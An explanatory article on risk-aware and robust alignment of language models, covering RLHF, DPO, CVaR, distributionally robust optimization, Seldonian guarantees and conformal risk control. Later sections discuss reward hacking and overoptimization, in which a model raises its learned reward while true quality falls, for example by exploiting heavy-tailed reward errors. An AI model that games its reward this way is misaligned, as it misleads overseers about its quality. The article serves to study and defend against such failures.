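# Risk-aware and robust alignment algorithms for generative models: what they aim to guarantee

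## How preference training works and what an average leaves out

Risk-aware and robust alignment algorithms train generative models, such as the language models behind chatbots, to behave acceptably in unusual and bad cases as well as in typical ones. Alignment here means fitting a model's behavior to what people want from it. Developers usually do this by raising the model's average score under a learned measure of human preference. Risk-aware methods are also designed to limit rare severe harm. Robust methods are designed to keep working when the rewards, labels, users or prompts differ from those that training assumed. Most of these methods change some step of a standard procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

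### From predicting text to scoring answers

A language model is first trained on a very large body of text to assign a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). It generates text by drawing one token after another. At this stage, it continues a prompt and may never answer it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a model that might follow a question about the capital of France with the same question about Germany and then Italy.

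Supervised fine-tuning corrects this by continuing the next-token training on a smaller set of prompts with good responses, so that the model starts to answer. The resulting model usually serves as the reference policy, which later training must not drift too far from. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives a probability to each available action. For a language model, the action is a whole response.

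Good responses take time to write. People often find it easier to judge which of two responses is better, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*, so the next stage uses comparisons. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set the pattern at OpenAI with InstructGPT, which they describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The fine-tuning stage used about 13,000 prompts, and the comparison stage used about 33,000. They hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to each comparison prompt, and a ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs.

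To get from pairs to scores, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model of choice. It gives every response y to a prompt x a hidden score r(x, y), and it makes the probability of a preference depend only on the gap between two scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

When two responses have equal scores, people choose each one half the time. If the scores differ by 1, they choose the higher-scoring response in 73% of comparisons, and if the scores differ by 2, they choose it in 88%.

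Developers train a reward model to estimate the hidden scores. It is normally a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for prompt x and response y. Training minimizes −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), averaged over the dataset, where y_w is the response the annotator preferred and y_l is the other one. The loss falls as the preferred response's score rises relative to the other's.

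This formula depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged. Comparisons therefore cannot determine whether a response is good or bad in absolute terms. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by convention, shifting the scores so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero. Methods discussed later, which put a limit on a learned score of harm, need a zero point that comparisons alone do not supply.

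### The objective and its solution

In the last stage the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts probability toward the responses that scored well. Chasing the score alone goes wrong. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, cite earlier work in which the quality of responses fell when training maximized the reward directly. Developers therefore add a KL penalty, a charge for moving the model's output probabilities away from those of the reference policy. With π for the model in training and π_ref for the reference policy, the objective is:

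maximize over π: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The average runs over prompts in the training set and over responses that the model itself generates. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over those same responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the trained model favors responses that the reference policy rarely gives. The number β sets the weight of this penalty, so a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference policy it started from and leaves it less freedom to increase reward. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the model's responses similar to those on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the model from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

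This problem has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best policy is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short. Call the policy in this formula the target. Substituting it into the objective turns the objective, for each prompt, into β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π and the target. The first term does not depend on π. The second is smallest when π equals the target.

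To see how the formula behaves, suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets, and the model has three possible responses. Response A explains the risk and suggests asking a pharmacist. Response B only tells the user to see a doctor. Response C claims any dose is fine.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.5 |
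|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 2 | 56.2% | 78.3% |
| B | 60% | 1 | 41.3% | 21.2% |
| C | 10% | 0 | 2.5% | 0.5% |

For β = 1 the three weights are 0.3 · e² = 2.217, 0.6 · e = 1.631 and 0.1 · 1 = 0.1. They sum to 3.948, and dividing each by that sum gives the fourth column. The best policy is this mixture, which has an average reward of 1.54 and a KL penalty of 0.16, for a net value of about 1.37. Giving response A every time would raise the reward to 2, but the penalty would be log(1/0.3), about 1.20, for a net value of only 0.80.

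A real model has too many possible responses for Z(x) to be computed, so developers approach the solution by sampling responses and updating the model with gradient steps. Ouyang and colleagues did this with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a general-purpose reinforcement-learning algorithm, on about 31,000 prompts. Their labelers preferred the largest resulting model's output to that of GPT-3, its starting model, 85% of the time.

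### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the closed form also works backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy that is optimal for it:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The awkward term Z(x) depends on the prompt alone, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two responses to the same prompt. So Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model itself, which training averages over the comparisons:

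−log σ(β log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)])

This method, direct preference optimization (DPO), needs only a fixed file of comparisons, with no separate reward model and no text generation during training. It replaces the reward with the quantity β log(π/π_ref). Rafailov and colleagues prove that any reward function differs from one of this form by at most a constant for each prompt, so the substitution excludes no reward function that matters. In their experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat RLHF with PPO on summarization and single-turn dialogue.

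The gradient of the loss raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other. It weights each pair in proportion to σ of the model's implicit reward for the rejected response minus its implicit reward for the preferred one, so a pair gets more weight the more the model disagrees with its label. This is sensible when the label is right. But if an annotator clicked the wrong button, a model that ranks the pair correctly disagrees with the label, so the mislabeled pair gets a large weight.

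Researchers align image generators with the same objective. People choose between two images generated from one text prompt, and training raises the score learned from these choices while a KL penalty keeps the generator close to its starting point. Diffusion models build an image by removing noise over many steps, and there is no simple formula for the probability of the finished image, so the methods use the probabilities of single steps or a bound on the probability of the finished image.

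Preference training is now one of several stages. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert places it between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. He also describes recent recipes that train several specialist models and then distill them into one. Preference training still covers the qualities that no program can check, such as tone, tact and much of what makes a response harmful.

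### What goes into the average

Suppose one model always gives responses with a reward of 1, while another gives responses with a reward of 1.1 in 99% of cases and a disastrous response, with a reward of −8.9, in the other 1%. Both average 1, so apart from the KL term the objective scores them equally. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome over the worst share α of cases, would be lower for the second model. The closed form multiplies the reference probability by a positive number, so it never reduces the probability of a response with a finite score to zero. In the ibuprofen example with β = 0.5, the model would still give response C about 4,800 times in a million such conversations.

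The reward also mixes two kinds of quality. Chittepu and colleagues observe that standard RLHF generally trains a single reward model for both helpfulness and harmlessness, or combines two models by rule of thumb. A gain in one quality can then offset a loss in the other. Ouyang and colleagues report that when the two conflicted, they put helpfulness first in training and asked labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation.

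Prompts enter the average in proportion to their frequency in the training set, so a kind of request that makes up one prompt in ten thousand carries a ten-thousandth of the weight, however high the stakes. The InstructGPT prompts came mainly from customers trying out OpenAI's models on its website. OpenAI had admitted most of these customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees, and more than 96% of the data was in English. The evaluation prompts came from the same source. Labelers marked responses for violent content, harmful advice and the denigration of protected groups, among other faults, but these appeared too rarely for Ouyang and colleagues to find statistically significant differences between models. An evaluation of that size can show that people prefer a model, but it is too small to show that the model's rare failures have become rarer.

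Prompts and preferences also change after the data is collected. In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) explain that later users may want something different from what a fixed dataset records because of region, demography, language and social trends. They use distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which minimizes the loss under the worst distribution in a chosen set instead of under the training data alone.

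The function r(x, y) takes the prompt and the response as inputs, but not the person judging them. All annotators therefore share one set of scores, and the Bradley-Terry model treats their disagreements as noise. In the InstructGPT data, two labelers from the training group chose the same response only about 73% of the time. Most comparisons had only one labeler because of cost, which makes it hard to tell a mistake from a real difference of opinion.

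*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that standard preference training implicitly combines annotators' preferences by Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option a point for each rival it beats on each ballot. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators rank a blunt answer first, a hedged one second and a refusal last, while the other 40 rank the hedged answer first, the refusal second and the blunt answer last. If annotators compare all pairs equally often, the blunt answer wins 60% of its comparisons. The hedged answer wins 40% against the blunt one and 100% against the refusal, an average of 70%, so the reward model scores it highest even though a majority prefers the blunt answer to either alternative.

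One can defend that outcome as a reasonable compromise, but it comes from the loss function without the developer having chosen it. Small groups fare worse under this rule, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the smoothing away of rare but important preferences among the failures to expect from it. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that when a text disproportionately affects a minority, the preferences of labelers from that minority should perhaps count for more. They also report some evidence on the other side. When they split their labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four, the models predicted the remaining group's preferences with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for the groups in training. That is a small loss, though all five groups came from a pool that OpenAI had selected partly for agreement with its own researchers.

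All of this assumes that the reward model has learned the annotators' combined preferences correctly. But it learns from a finite number of comparisons, and the formula for the optimal policy puts its errors into an exponent, so an error of size e multiplies the odds of a response by exp(e/β). In the ibuprofen example, if annotators tended to like a confident tone, the reward model might give the dangerous response C a score of 3 instead of 0. C's share after training would then rise from 2.5% to 34% with β = 1, and from 0.5% to 66% with β = 0.5, where the error multiplies its odds by about 400. The average learned reward goes up in both cases. Researchers call it over-optimization when training keeps raising the learned reward while true quality falls. DPO is vulnerable to the same problem because its implicit reward comes from the same comparisons.

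## Before 2022: measures of risk and robustness from finance, control and statistics

Alignment researchers have borrowed tools that investors, control engineers and statisticians developed to deal with rare large losses and unreliable data. An alignment algorithm is risk-aware if its objective or its limits depend on the whole spread of harm across cases, not only on the average. It is robust if its result still holds when the true rewards, labels or prompts differ from the assumed ones within a stated range. The developer chooses how to summarize the spread and how wide to make the range.

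Suppose each reply gets a harm score, where higher is worse. In a test of 100 replies, model A scores 1 on every reply, while model B scores 0 on 98 replies and 50 on the other two. Both average 1, so a limit on the average score accepts both models or rejects both. Rockafellar (2007), in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, objects to such limits in general because nobody would accept a building that meets its safety requirement only on average. Averages suit long-running operations in which good and bad results can cancel out.

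### Reducing a spread of costs to one number

One traditional remedy adds a penalty for variation, such as the standard deviation, to the mean cost. Model B's costs have a standard deviation of 7, so it scores 1 + 7 = 8, while model A scores 1. A serious flaw of this measure is that it can count a pure improvement as an increase in risk. If developers improved model A so that 10 of its 100 replies cost 0 instead of 1, its mean would fall to 0.9, but its standard deviation would rise from 0 to 0.3, so its score would rise to 1.2.

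Control theorists took another route. Howard and Matheson (1972), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, studied an agent that acts repeatedly, where each action affects both its reward and the situation it faces next. They maximized the certain equivalent, which is the guaranteed reward that a decision-maker would accept in place of the uncertain one, and they assumed constant sensitivity to risk. This leads to exponential utility. For a cost C, with E standing for the average, the corresponding measure is

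ρ_γ(C) = (1/γ) · log E[exp(γC)], with γ > 0

For small γ, the entropic risk is close to the mean plus γ/2 times the variance, and as γ grows it approaches the largest possible cost. Model A scores 1 for every γ. Model B scores 1.29 with γ = 0.01, 4.04 with γ = 0.05 and 46.1 with γ = 1. γ is hard to choose because its effect depends on the units of cost. If every cost is divided by ten, γ must be ten times as large to have the same effect, and the scores from a learned cost model have no natural unit.

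Value at risk (VaR) is easier to interpret. For a share α of worst cases, it is the smallest cost that at least 1 − α of cases do not exceed:

VaR_α(C) = min { z : P(C ≤ z) ≥ 1 − α }

International banking rules use this measure. With α = 5%, model A's VaR is 1 and model B's is 0, because 98% of model B's replies have zero loss. VaR therefore ranks B as safer, and would still do so if each of the two bad replies had a loss of a million. With α = 1%, model B's VaR rises to 50.

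The VaR of a total cost can also exceed the sum of the VaRs of its parts. If a user receives three replies from model B, each with an independent 2% chance of costing 50, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 5.9%. The 5% VaR of the whole conversation is then 50, although the 5% VaR of each reply is 0. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, count this among VaR's faults. They also note that VaR is hard to minimize from samples, because an optimizer can get stuck in one of many local minima.

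They proposed minimizing CVaR (also called expected shortfall or average value at risk), which is the average loss over the worst share α of cases. The worst 5% of model B's replies are the two with a loss of 50 and three with a loss of 0, so its CVaR is 100/5 = 20. Model A's CVaR is 1.

Rockafellar and Uryasev first defined CVaR as the average of all losses at or above VaR, assuming that losses vary continuously. For model B, whose 5% VaR is 0, that definition would average all 100 replies and give 1. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extended CVaR to the discrete losses that any finite test produces. The general definition includes only as many of the cases with a loss equal to VaR as are needed to bring the tail to exactly α, which for model B means three harmless replies.

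CVaR became practical because of a formula in their first paper:

CVaR_α(C) = min over t of { t + (1/α) · E[max(0, C − t)] }

The minimizing t is the VaR (the lowest such t, if there are several). For model B with α = 5%, setting t = 0 gives 20 × 0.02 × 50 = 20, while t = 10 gives 10 + 20 × 0.02 × 40 = 26. An optimizer can adjust t and the decision together using sampled losses, without first locating the tail. Rockafellar and Uryasev used this to divide a portfolio between large US companies, government bonds and small companies. They proved that if losses follow a normal distribution and the required return is binding, the portfolio with the lowest CVaR is the one with the lowest variance. Minimizing CVaR instead of variance is therefore useful when losses are lopsided, as model B's are.

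The meaning of α varies between papers. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, use it for the share of worst outcomes and average over low rewards instead of high costs. Rockafellar uses it for the remaining share, so his α of 0.95 means the worst 5%. Rockafellar and Uryasev call that level β and use α for the threshold t. A reader who takes "CVaR at 0.05" in Rockafellar's sense would average the worst 95% of model B's replies and get 1.05 instead of 20. Rockafellar's tutorial also gives the wrong bound for the set of distributions that corresponds to CVaR, with 1/α where its own definition requires 1/(1 − α).

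### Consistency, spectral measures and dominance

In the late 1990s Philippe Artzner and colleagues listed the properties that a sensible measure of risk should have, and they called measures with these properties coherent. In Rockafellar's version, a certain cost of c must score c. A cost that is never higher than another must not score higher. The measure R must also be convex, which for any two costs X and Y and any weight w between 0 and 1 means

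R((1 − w)X + wY) ≤ (1 − w)R(X) + wR(Y)

In finance, this means that diversifying a portfolio never adds risk. The basic definition also requires that doubling every cost doubles the score, and it includes a technical condition about limits.

CVaR meets all of these conditions. The mean plus standard deviation breaks one of them, because it can rate a model as riskier even when its costs are never higher, as happened with the improved model A. VaR is not convex, so the conversation of three replies could look riskier than its parts. The exponential measure fails only the scaling rule, and Rockafellar counts it as coherent in an extended sense. He also reports that others have questioned the scaling rule, under which harms that are ten times larger can't count as more than ten times worse.

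Coherence rules out measures that reward developers for making some replies worse, but it does not guarantee caution. The plain average and the maximum are both coherent, and so is judging a plan by its result in a single guessed future.

Between the average and the maximum lies a large family of spectral risk measures. Let Q_C(q) be the cost at quantile q, so that Q_C(0.98) is the cost that 98% of cases do not exceed. A spectral measure is a weighted average of these quantiles:

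ρ_φ(C) = ∫₀¹ φ(q) · Q_C(q) dq

The weights φ(q) must be non-negative, never decrease as q rises, and integrate to one. Equal weights give the mean, and a weight of 1/α on the worst share α of outcomes, with zero elsewhere, gives CVaR. VaR does not qualify because it puts all the weight on one quantile and none on the worse ones above it. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) builds such weights into training and suggests that a medical service could put nearly all the weight on the worst outcomes, while a general assistant could spread it more evenly.

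| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1 |
| Mean plus one standard deviation | 1 | 8 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.05 | 1 | 4.04 |
| VaR, worst 5% | 1 | 0 |
| VaR, worst 1% | 1 | 50 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 1 | 20 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 1 | 50 |
| Half mean, half CVaR at 5% (spectral) | 1 | 10.5 |
| Maximum | 1 | 50 |

Stochastic dominance compares cost distributions without requiring a choice of weights. Here, one distribution dominates another if its cost is no higher at any quantile. Its score is then no higher under any spectral measure, or under VaR at any level. In the example, neither model dominates the other, because model B is better at every quantile up to 98% and worse above that.

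Dominance leaves many pairs of models unranked, and a single very rare outcome can decide whether one model dominates another. A model whose replies all had zero cost, except for one in a million with a cost of 51, would fail to dominate model B. Second-order dominance is a weaker test that requires only that CVaR be no higher at every α, and model A passes it against model B. Sign conventions also cause confusion. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues treat the larger quantity as dominant, so in their notation the dominating cost distribution belongs to the more harmful model.

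### Why caution about the tail is also robustness

CVaR has a second interpretation that has nothing to do with tails. Let P be the distribution of cases in the test and Q a possible distribution of cases in use. Then

CVaR_α(C) = max of E_Q[C] over all Q with Q(case) ≤ P(case)/α for every case

CVaR is the highest average cost that can result when each case becomes at most 1/α times as common. To maximize the average, one assigns weight to the costliest case until it reaches its cap, then to the next costliest, and so on until the weights add up to one. Since each cap is 1/α times the case's original probability, all the weight goes to the worst share α of cases. The highest average is therefore the average cost over that share, which is CVaR.

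For model B with α = 5%, each reply has a probability of 1%, which can rise to at most 20%. The two harmful replies together can reach 40%, which gives an average cost of 0.4 × 50 = 20. So a developer who reports that the average cost of the worst 5% is at most 20 has also shown that the overall average stays at or below 20 if no kind of case becomes more than 20 times as common as in the test. Rockafellar explains that, more generally, every coherent measure in the basic sense is a worst-case average over some set of distributions, and every such set yields a coherent measure. The measure is the mean if the set contains only P, and the maximum if it contains every distribution over the tested cases.

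This kind of robustness doesn't cover cases missing from the test, because reweighting only changes how often known cases occur. It may also be too weak against people who deliberately seek out failures. If model B's two harmful replies came from two particular prompts, an attacker could send only those, raising their share from 2% to 100%. To cover that 50-fold increase, α would have to be 2% or less. For a failure on one prompt in a million, α would have to be one in a million or less.

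Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) begins with the set of distributions. The developer picks an uncertainty set U and then trains the model's parameters θ to

minimize over θ: max over Q in U of E_Q[loss(θ)]

The protection depends on which distributions U contains. U can contain all distributions within a given KL divergence of the training data, but these again only reweight known cases. Sets based on transport distance, which measures how far probability has to move between cases, can also include distributions with new cases near the old ones. A larger set protects against more changes but reduces performance more under ordinary conditions. Rockafellar gives the extreme example of a structure that must withstand any conceivable storm, flood or earthquake, for which there may be no acceptable design.

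The exponential measure fits the same pattern, with a charge in place of a hard cap:

ρ_γ(C) = max over Q of { E_Q[C] − (1/γ) · KL(Q ‖ P) }

With γ = 0.05, the worst choice of Q raises the share of model B's harmful replies from 2% to 19.9%. Subtracting the charge of 5.92 from the average cost under Q, which is then 9.96, gives the 4.04 in the table.

Standard preference training contains the same identity, with reward in place of cost, the model's output distribution in place of Q, the reference policy in place of P, and β in place of 1/γ. The maximum of the training objective for a prompt, β log Z(x), is therefore the exponential measure of reward under the reference policy. In the ibuprofen example with β = 1, it is log 3.948, or 1.37. Because training maximizes reward, the measure gives more weight to the upper end of the reward distribution. The KL penalty therefore does not make the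 model averse to rare harm.

### From a sample to a guarantee

This section has so far treated the distribution of costs as known. Developers only have samples, and a guarantee has to allow for the chance that these miss a rare failure. If 2% of a model's replies are harmful, a random test of 100 replies will contain no harmful ones about 13% of the time, and every measure in the table would then come out as zero.

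Thomas et al. (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, made that allowance part of the design of learning algorithms. Standard machine learning seeks a model with certain properties. They argued that designers should seek an algorithm with certain properties, whatever data it happens to receive. Users supply one or more functions g_i that are positive when a model's behavior is undesirable. If a(D) is the model that algorithm a returns when given data D, the requirement is

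P( g_i(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ_i, for every i

They called algorithms that satisfy it Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The probability is over the random draw of D. If many developers ran such an algorithm with δ = 5%, each on fresh data, at most about one in twenty would get a model that breaks the limit. The guarantee does not bound how badly those models break it.

Seldonian algorithms aim to shift much of the work of ensuring safety from the people who apply an algorithm to the researchers who design it, according to UMass Amherst's *safe and fair machine learning* page. UMass Amherst illustrates the need with three standard algorithms that predicted students' grades. In data on 43,303 students, the algorithms' average errors differed between men and women. A user of a Seldonian algorithm could define any gap above a chosen size as undesirable.

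A common design trains a candidate model on one part of the data and uses the rest for a safety test, which leaves less data for training. The test computes an upper confidence bound on g, and the algorithm returns the candidate only if the bound is at or below zero. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution.

A developer tests model B against a limit of 2 on its average cost, with δ = 5%, knowing only that costs lie between 0 and 50. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, adds a margin of 50 · √(log(1/δ)/(2n)) for n test replies. With 100 replies the margin is 6.1, so the bound is about 7.1 and the model fails the test, although its true average is 1. Reducing the margin to 1 would take about 3,750 replies. Sharper bounds need fewer replies, but the number needed grows quickly as harms become rarer and more severe. Researchers first applied this design to preference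 training in 2025.

Conformal risk control, which dates from 2022 and extends an older method called conformal prediction, gives a different kind of guarantee. It leaves the model alone and sets one threshold λ, for example the highest danger score at which a filter lets a reply through. Let L_i(λ) be the loss on calibration case i, let M be the largest possible loss, and let ε be the limit. As Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Risk Training*, state the rule, the developer chooses the largest λ for which

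(M + L₁(λ) + … + L_n(λ)) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

The expected loss on the next case is then at most ε, provided that some threshold meets the condition. The next case's loss is still unknown, so the term M counts it as the worst possible loss. If the loss is 1 when a harmful reply gets through and 0 otherwise, and ε is 1%, a calibration set of 999 cases allows 9 such errors. A set of 99 allows none, and with fewer than 99 cases no threshold can meet the condition.

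The result holds for any model and any distribution of cases, under two main assumptions. First, the calibration cases and the next case must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. This fails if users change their behavior after calibration. Second, the loss must never fall as the threshold becomes more permissive. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Conformal Policy Control* that this second condition lets the method search from permissive thresholds to strict ones and stop at the first that works. Loosening a filter never reduces the number of harmful replies that pass, so that number meets the condition. The share of false claims among the claims that pass may not meet it, because that share can rise or fall as the filter loosens.

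The conformal guarantee also holds only on average over calibration sets, so one set may yield a threshold with a true error rate of 1.3% if others yield lower rates. A Seldonian algorithm instead limits the probability of drawing such a set. Both approaches can apply to tail measures. For example, Yeh and colleagues extend the conformal rule from expected loss to CVaR. Later researchers adapted conformal methods to the text that language models generate.

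### Five questions to ask of any guarantee

Claims that an aligned model is "safe" or "robust" with some stated probability can differ in all of the following ways.

1. Which quantity does it bound? A limit of 2 on average cost admits model B, and the same limit on the 5% CVaR excludes it. A limit of 0.5 on the 5% VaR admits model B and excludes model A.

2. Over which randomness? Costs vary because the model draws its replies at random, because prompts vary, because another round of annotation would have produced a different reward estimate, and because the training data is itself a sample. Liu and colleagues compute CVaR over the possible replies to each prompt and then average over prompts. If model B always gave harmful replies to the same two prompts out of 100 and harmless ones to the rest, replies to any one prompt would not vary, and this calculation would give 1. Pooling all prompts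 and replies gives 20.

3. Against which changes? A bound may hold only for cases like those in the calibration set, for any reweighting of them up to a factor of 1/α, or for every distribution in some other uncertainty set. Changes outside the set can break it.

4. With what confidence? A Seldonian algorithm breaks its limit with probability at most δ. Conformal risk control bounds an average over calibration sets. A CVaR computed directly from a test sample comes with no confidence statement at all, and with 100 replies the 1% CVaR rests on a single reply.

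5. Who or what measures harm? All the calculations above take the cost of a reply as given, but in practice a cost model or a human grader supplies it. If the grader scores one of model B's two harmful replies as 0, the 5% CVaR falls from 20 to 10, and a larger sample with the same grader would not reveal the mistake. People disagree about harm as they do about preferences, and Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, argue that evaluations hide this too. If two people in ten would assign a reply a cost of 50 and the other eight would assign 0, averaging their labels records a cost of 10, and even the maximum over all replies will then understate what those two people consider severe.

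## From 2022: training against errors in the learned reward

Reward models score some responses too highly, and preference training moves a language model toward those responses. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton first studied this effect systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgments are expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model labeled the comparisons on which they trained smaller reward models, called proxies. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and scored its responses with the gold model.

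As the language model moved away from the reference policy, its proxy score kept rising, but its gold score rose and then fell. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a persistent problem that larger proxies and more training data reduced but did not remove.

Only some kinds of error make true quality fall. Suppose that quality and error are independent across responses, and that both follow a normal distribution with variance 1. Among responses with a learned reward of u, the average true quality is then u/2, so selecting for higher learned rewards still raises average quality, but by only half as much as the reward model predicts. Quality can fall if errors are much larger for some kinds of response than for others, if they tend to be higher when quality is lower, or if a few are extreme.

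### Several reward models instead of one

Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with the same settings. The models differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting values of the final layer and the order of the training examples. The researchers compared three ways of combining the scores of such a group, called an ensemble:

- the mean of the scores
- the lowest score
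- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets the size of the penalty for disagreement

In the ibuprofen example with β = 1, scoring the dangerous response C at 3 instead of 0 raised its share from 2.5% to 34%. An ensemble helps if only one of its five members makes this mistake.

| Rule | C's share if one member of five scores it 3 | C's share if all five score it 3 |
|---|---|---|
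| Mean | 4.5% | 34% |
| Lowest score | 2.5% | 34% |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 2.3% | 34% |

Taking the lowest score protects against overrated responses as long as at least one member does not overrate them. But a good response is also penalized if just one member scores it too low. If a single member scored the helpful response A at −1 instead of 2, A's share would drop from 56% to 6%.

Coste and colleagues used a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, proxies with 7 million to 1.3 billion, and a gold model with 7 billion. Human annotators often disagree about a quarter of the time, so in some runs the researchers flipped 25% of the gold model's labels. They optimized with best-of-n sampling and with PPO. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and returns the one with the highest learned reward, without changing the model. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is log n − (n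 − 1)/n, which is 8.4 at n = 12,500, the largest value they tried.

In best-of-n sampling with 44-million-parameter proxies, all three rules improved the final gold score over single reward models, by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with flipped labels. The lowest-score and variance rules showed no over-optimization in either case, but the mean rule did with flipped labels.

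Over-optimization was harder to prevent with PPO. The two cautious rules reduced it, but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty (weight 0.01). A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to eliminate it, which lowered performance considerably. Using an ensemble added to the benefit of larger reward models, and it takes fewer resources than enlarging the model because developers can fine-tune several copies of a model they have already pretrained.

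Random label flips are a mild test, however, because they don't favor any particular feature of a response. If annotators tend to like a confident tone, every member trained on their comparisons can learn the same preference. The members then agree, so none of the rules has any effect, as the last column of the table shows. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduce reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward, but do not end it, because the members share errors. Disagreement within an ensemble is therefore at best a partial measure of how wrong the reward may be.

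### Why a KL penalty can fail

Developers also rely on the KL penalty to contain whatever errors remain. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that the penalty can fail completely if the errors are heavy-tailed. A reward is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t falls more slowly than exp(−ct) for every positive c. If the reward is heavy-tailed, then for any target M and any budget ε, some policy has an average reward above M and a KL divergence from the reference policy below ε.

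Suppose that the reference policy's responses have a reward above t with probability 1/t², for every t from 1 upward. Its average reward is 2. Now build a new policy that gives responses with rewards above t with probability 1/√t and otherwise behaves as before. For t = 1,000,000, the probability of such responses rises from one in a trillion to one in a thousand. With a 1/t² tail, the average reward among responses above t is 2t, or 2 million, so the overall average rises by about 2,000. The KL divergence is

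0.001 · log(0.001 / 10⁻¹²) + 0.999 · log(0.999 / (1 − 10⁻¹²)) ≈ 0.02

Raising t further makes the policy look better by both measures. At t = 10¹², the average reward rises by about 2 million and the KL divergence shrinks to about 0.00004. This happens because the KL penalty depends on the logarithm of how much more common a response becomes, and in a heavy-tailed distribution that logarithm grows much more slowly than the reward.

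This trick doesn't work with light tails. If rewards under the reference policy follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, a policy with a KL divergence of d from the reference can raise the average reward by at most √(2d). For d = 0.02 the limit is 0.2, compared with 2,000 in the heavy-tailed example.

The same limit explains why users would gain nothing. If true quality is light-tailed and only the reward model's error is heavy-tailed, a policy with a KL divergence near zero can have an enormous learned reward, but its true quality can hardly differ from the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty toward zero raises true quality without bound. They acknowledge that independence probably does not hold in practice.

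They then measured two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. The Pythia model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chat model. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with an outlier that could point to a heavy tail. Because samples rarely reach the extreme tail, they also searched for inputs that Starling scored unusually highly. A policy that produced the highest-scoring of these inputs 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 but would raise the average reward by less than 0.03, a very small gain for that much divergence.

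The theorem describes a danger that these two reward models did not clearly show. It also shows only that certain policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues note that training may not find them. Developers can rule out the problem by capping rewards. But a capped reward can still be wrong, and the over-optimization that Gao and colleagues measured did not require heavy tails.

### A penalty on large probability ratios

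Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence of order α, where α is greater than 1 (and has nothing to do with the tail share α in CVaR):

D_α(π ‖ π_ref) = (1/(α − 1)) · log of the average of (π/π_ref)^α over responses from π_ref

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1. At higher orders, the power α makes large increases in probability raise the divergence much more. The policy with one reply in a thousand scoring above a million has a KL divergence of 0.02 but a Rényi divergence of 13.8 at order 2.

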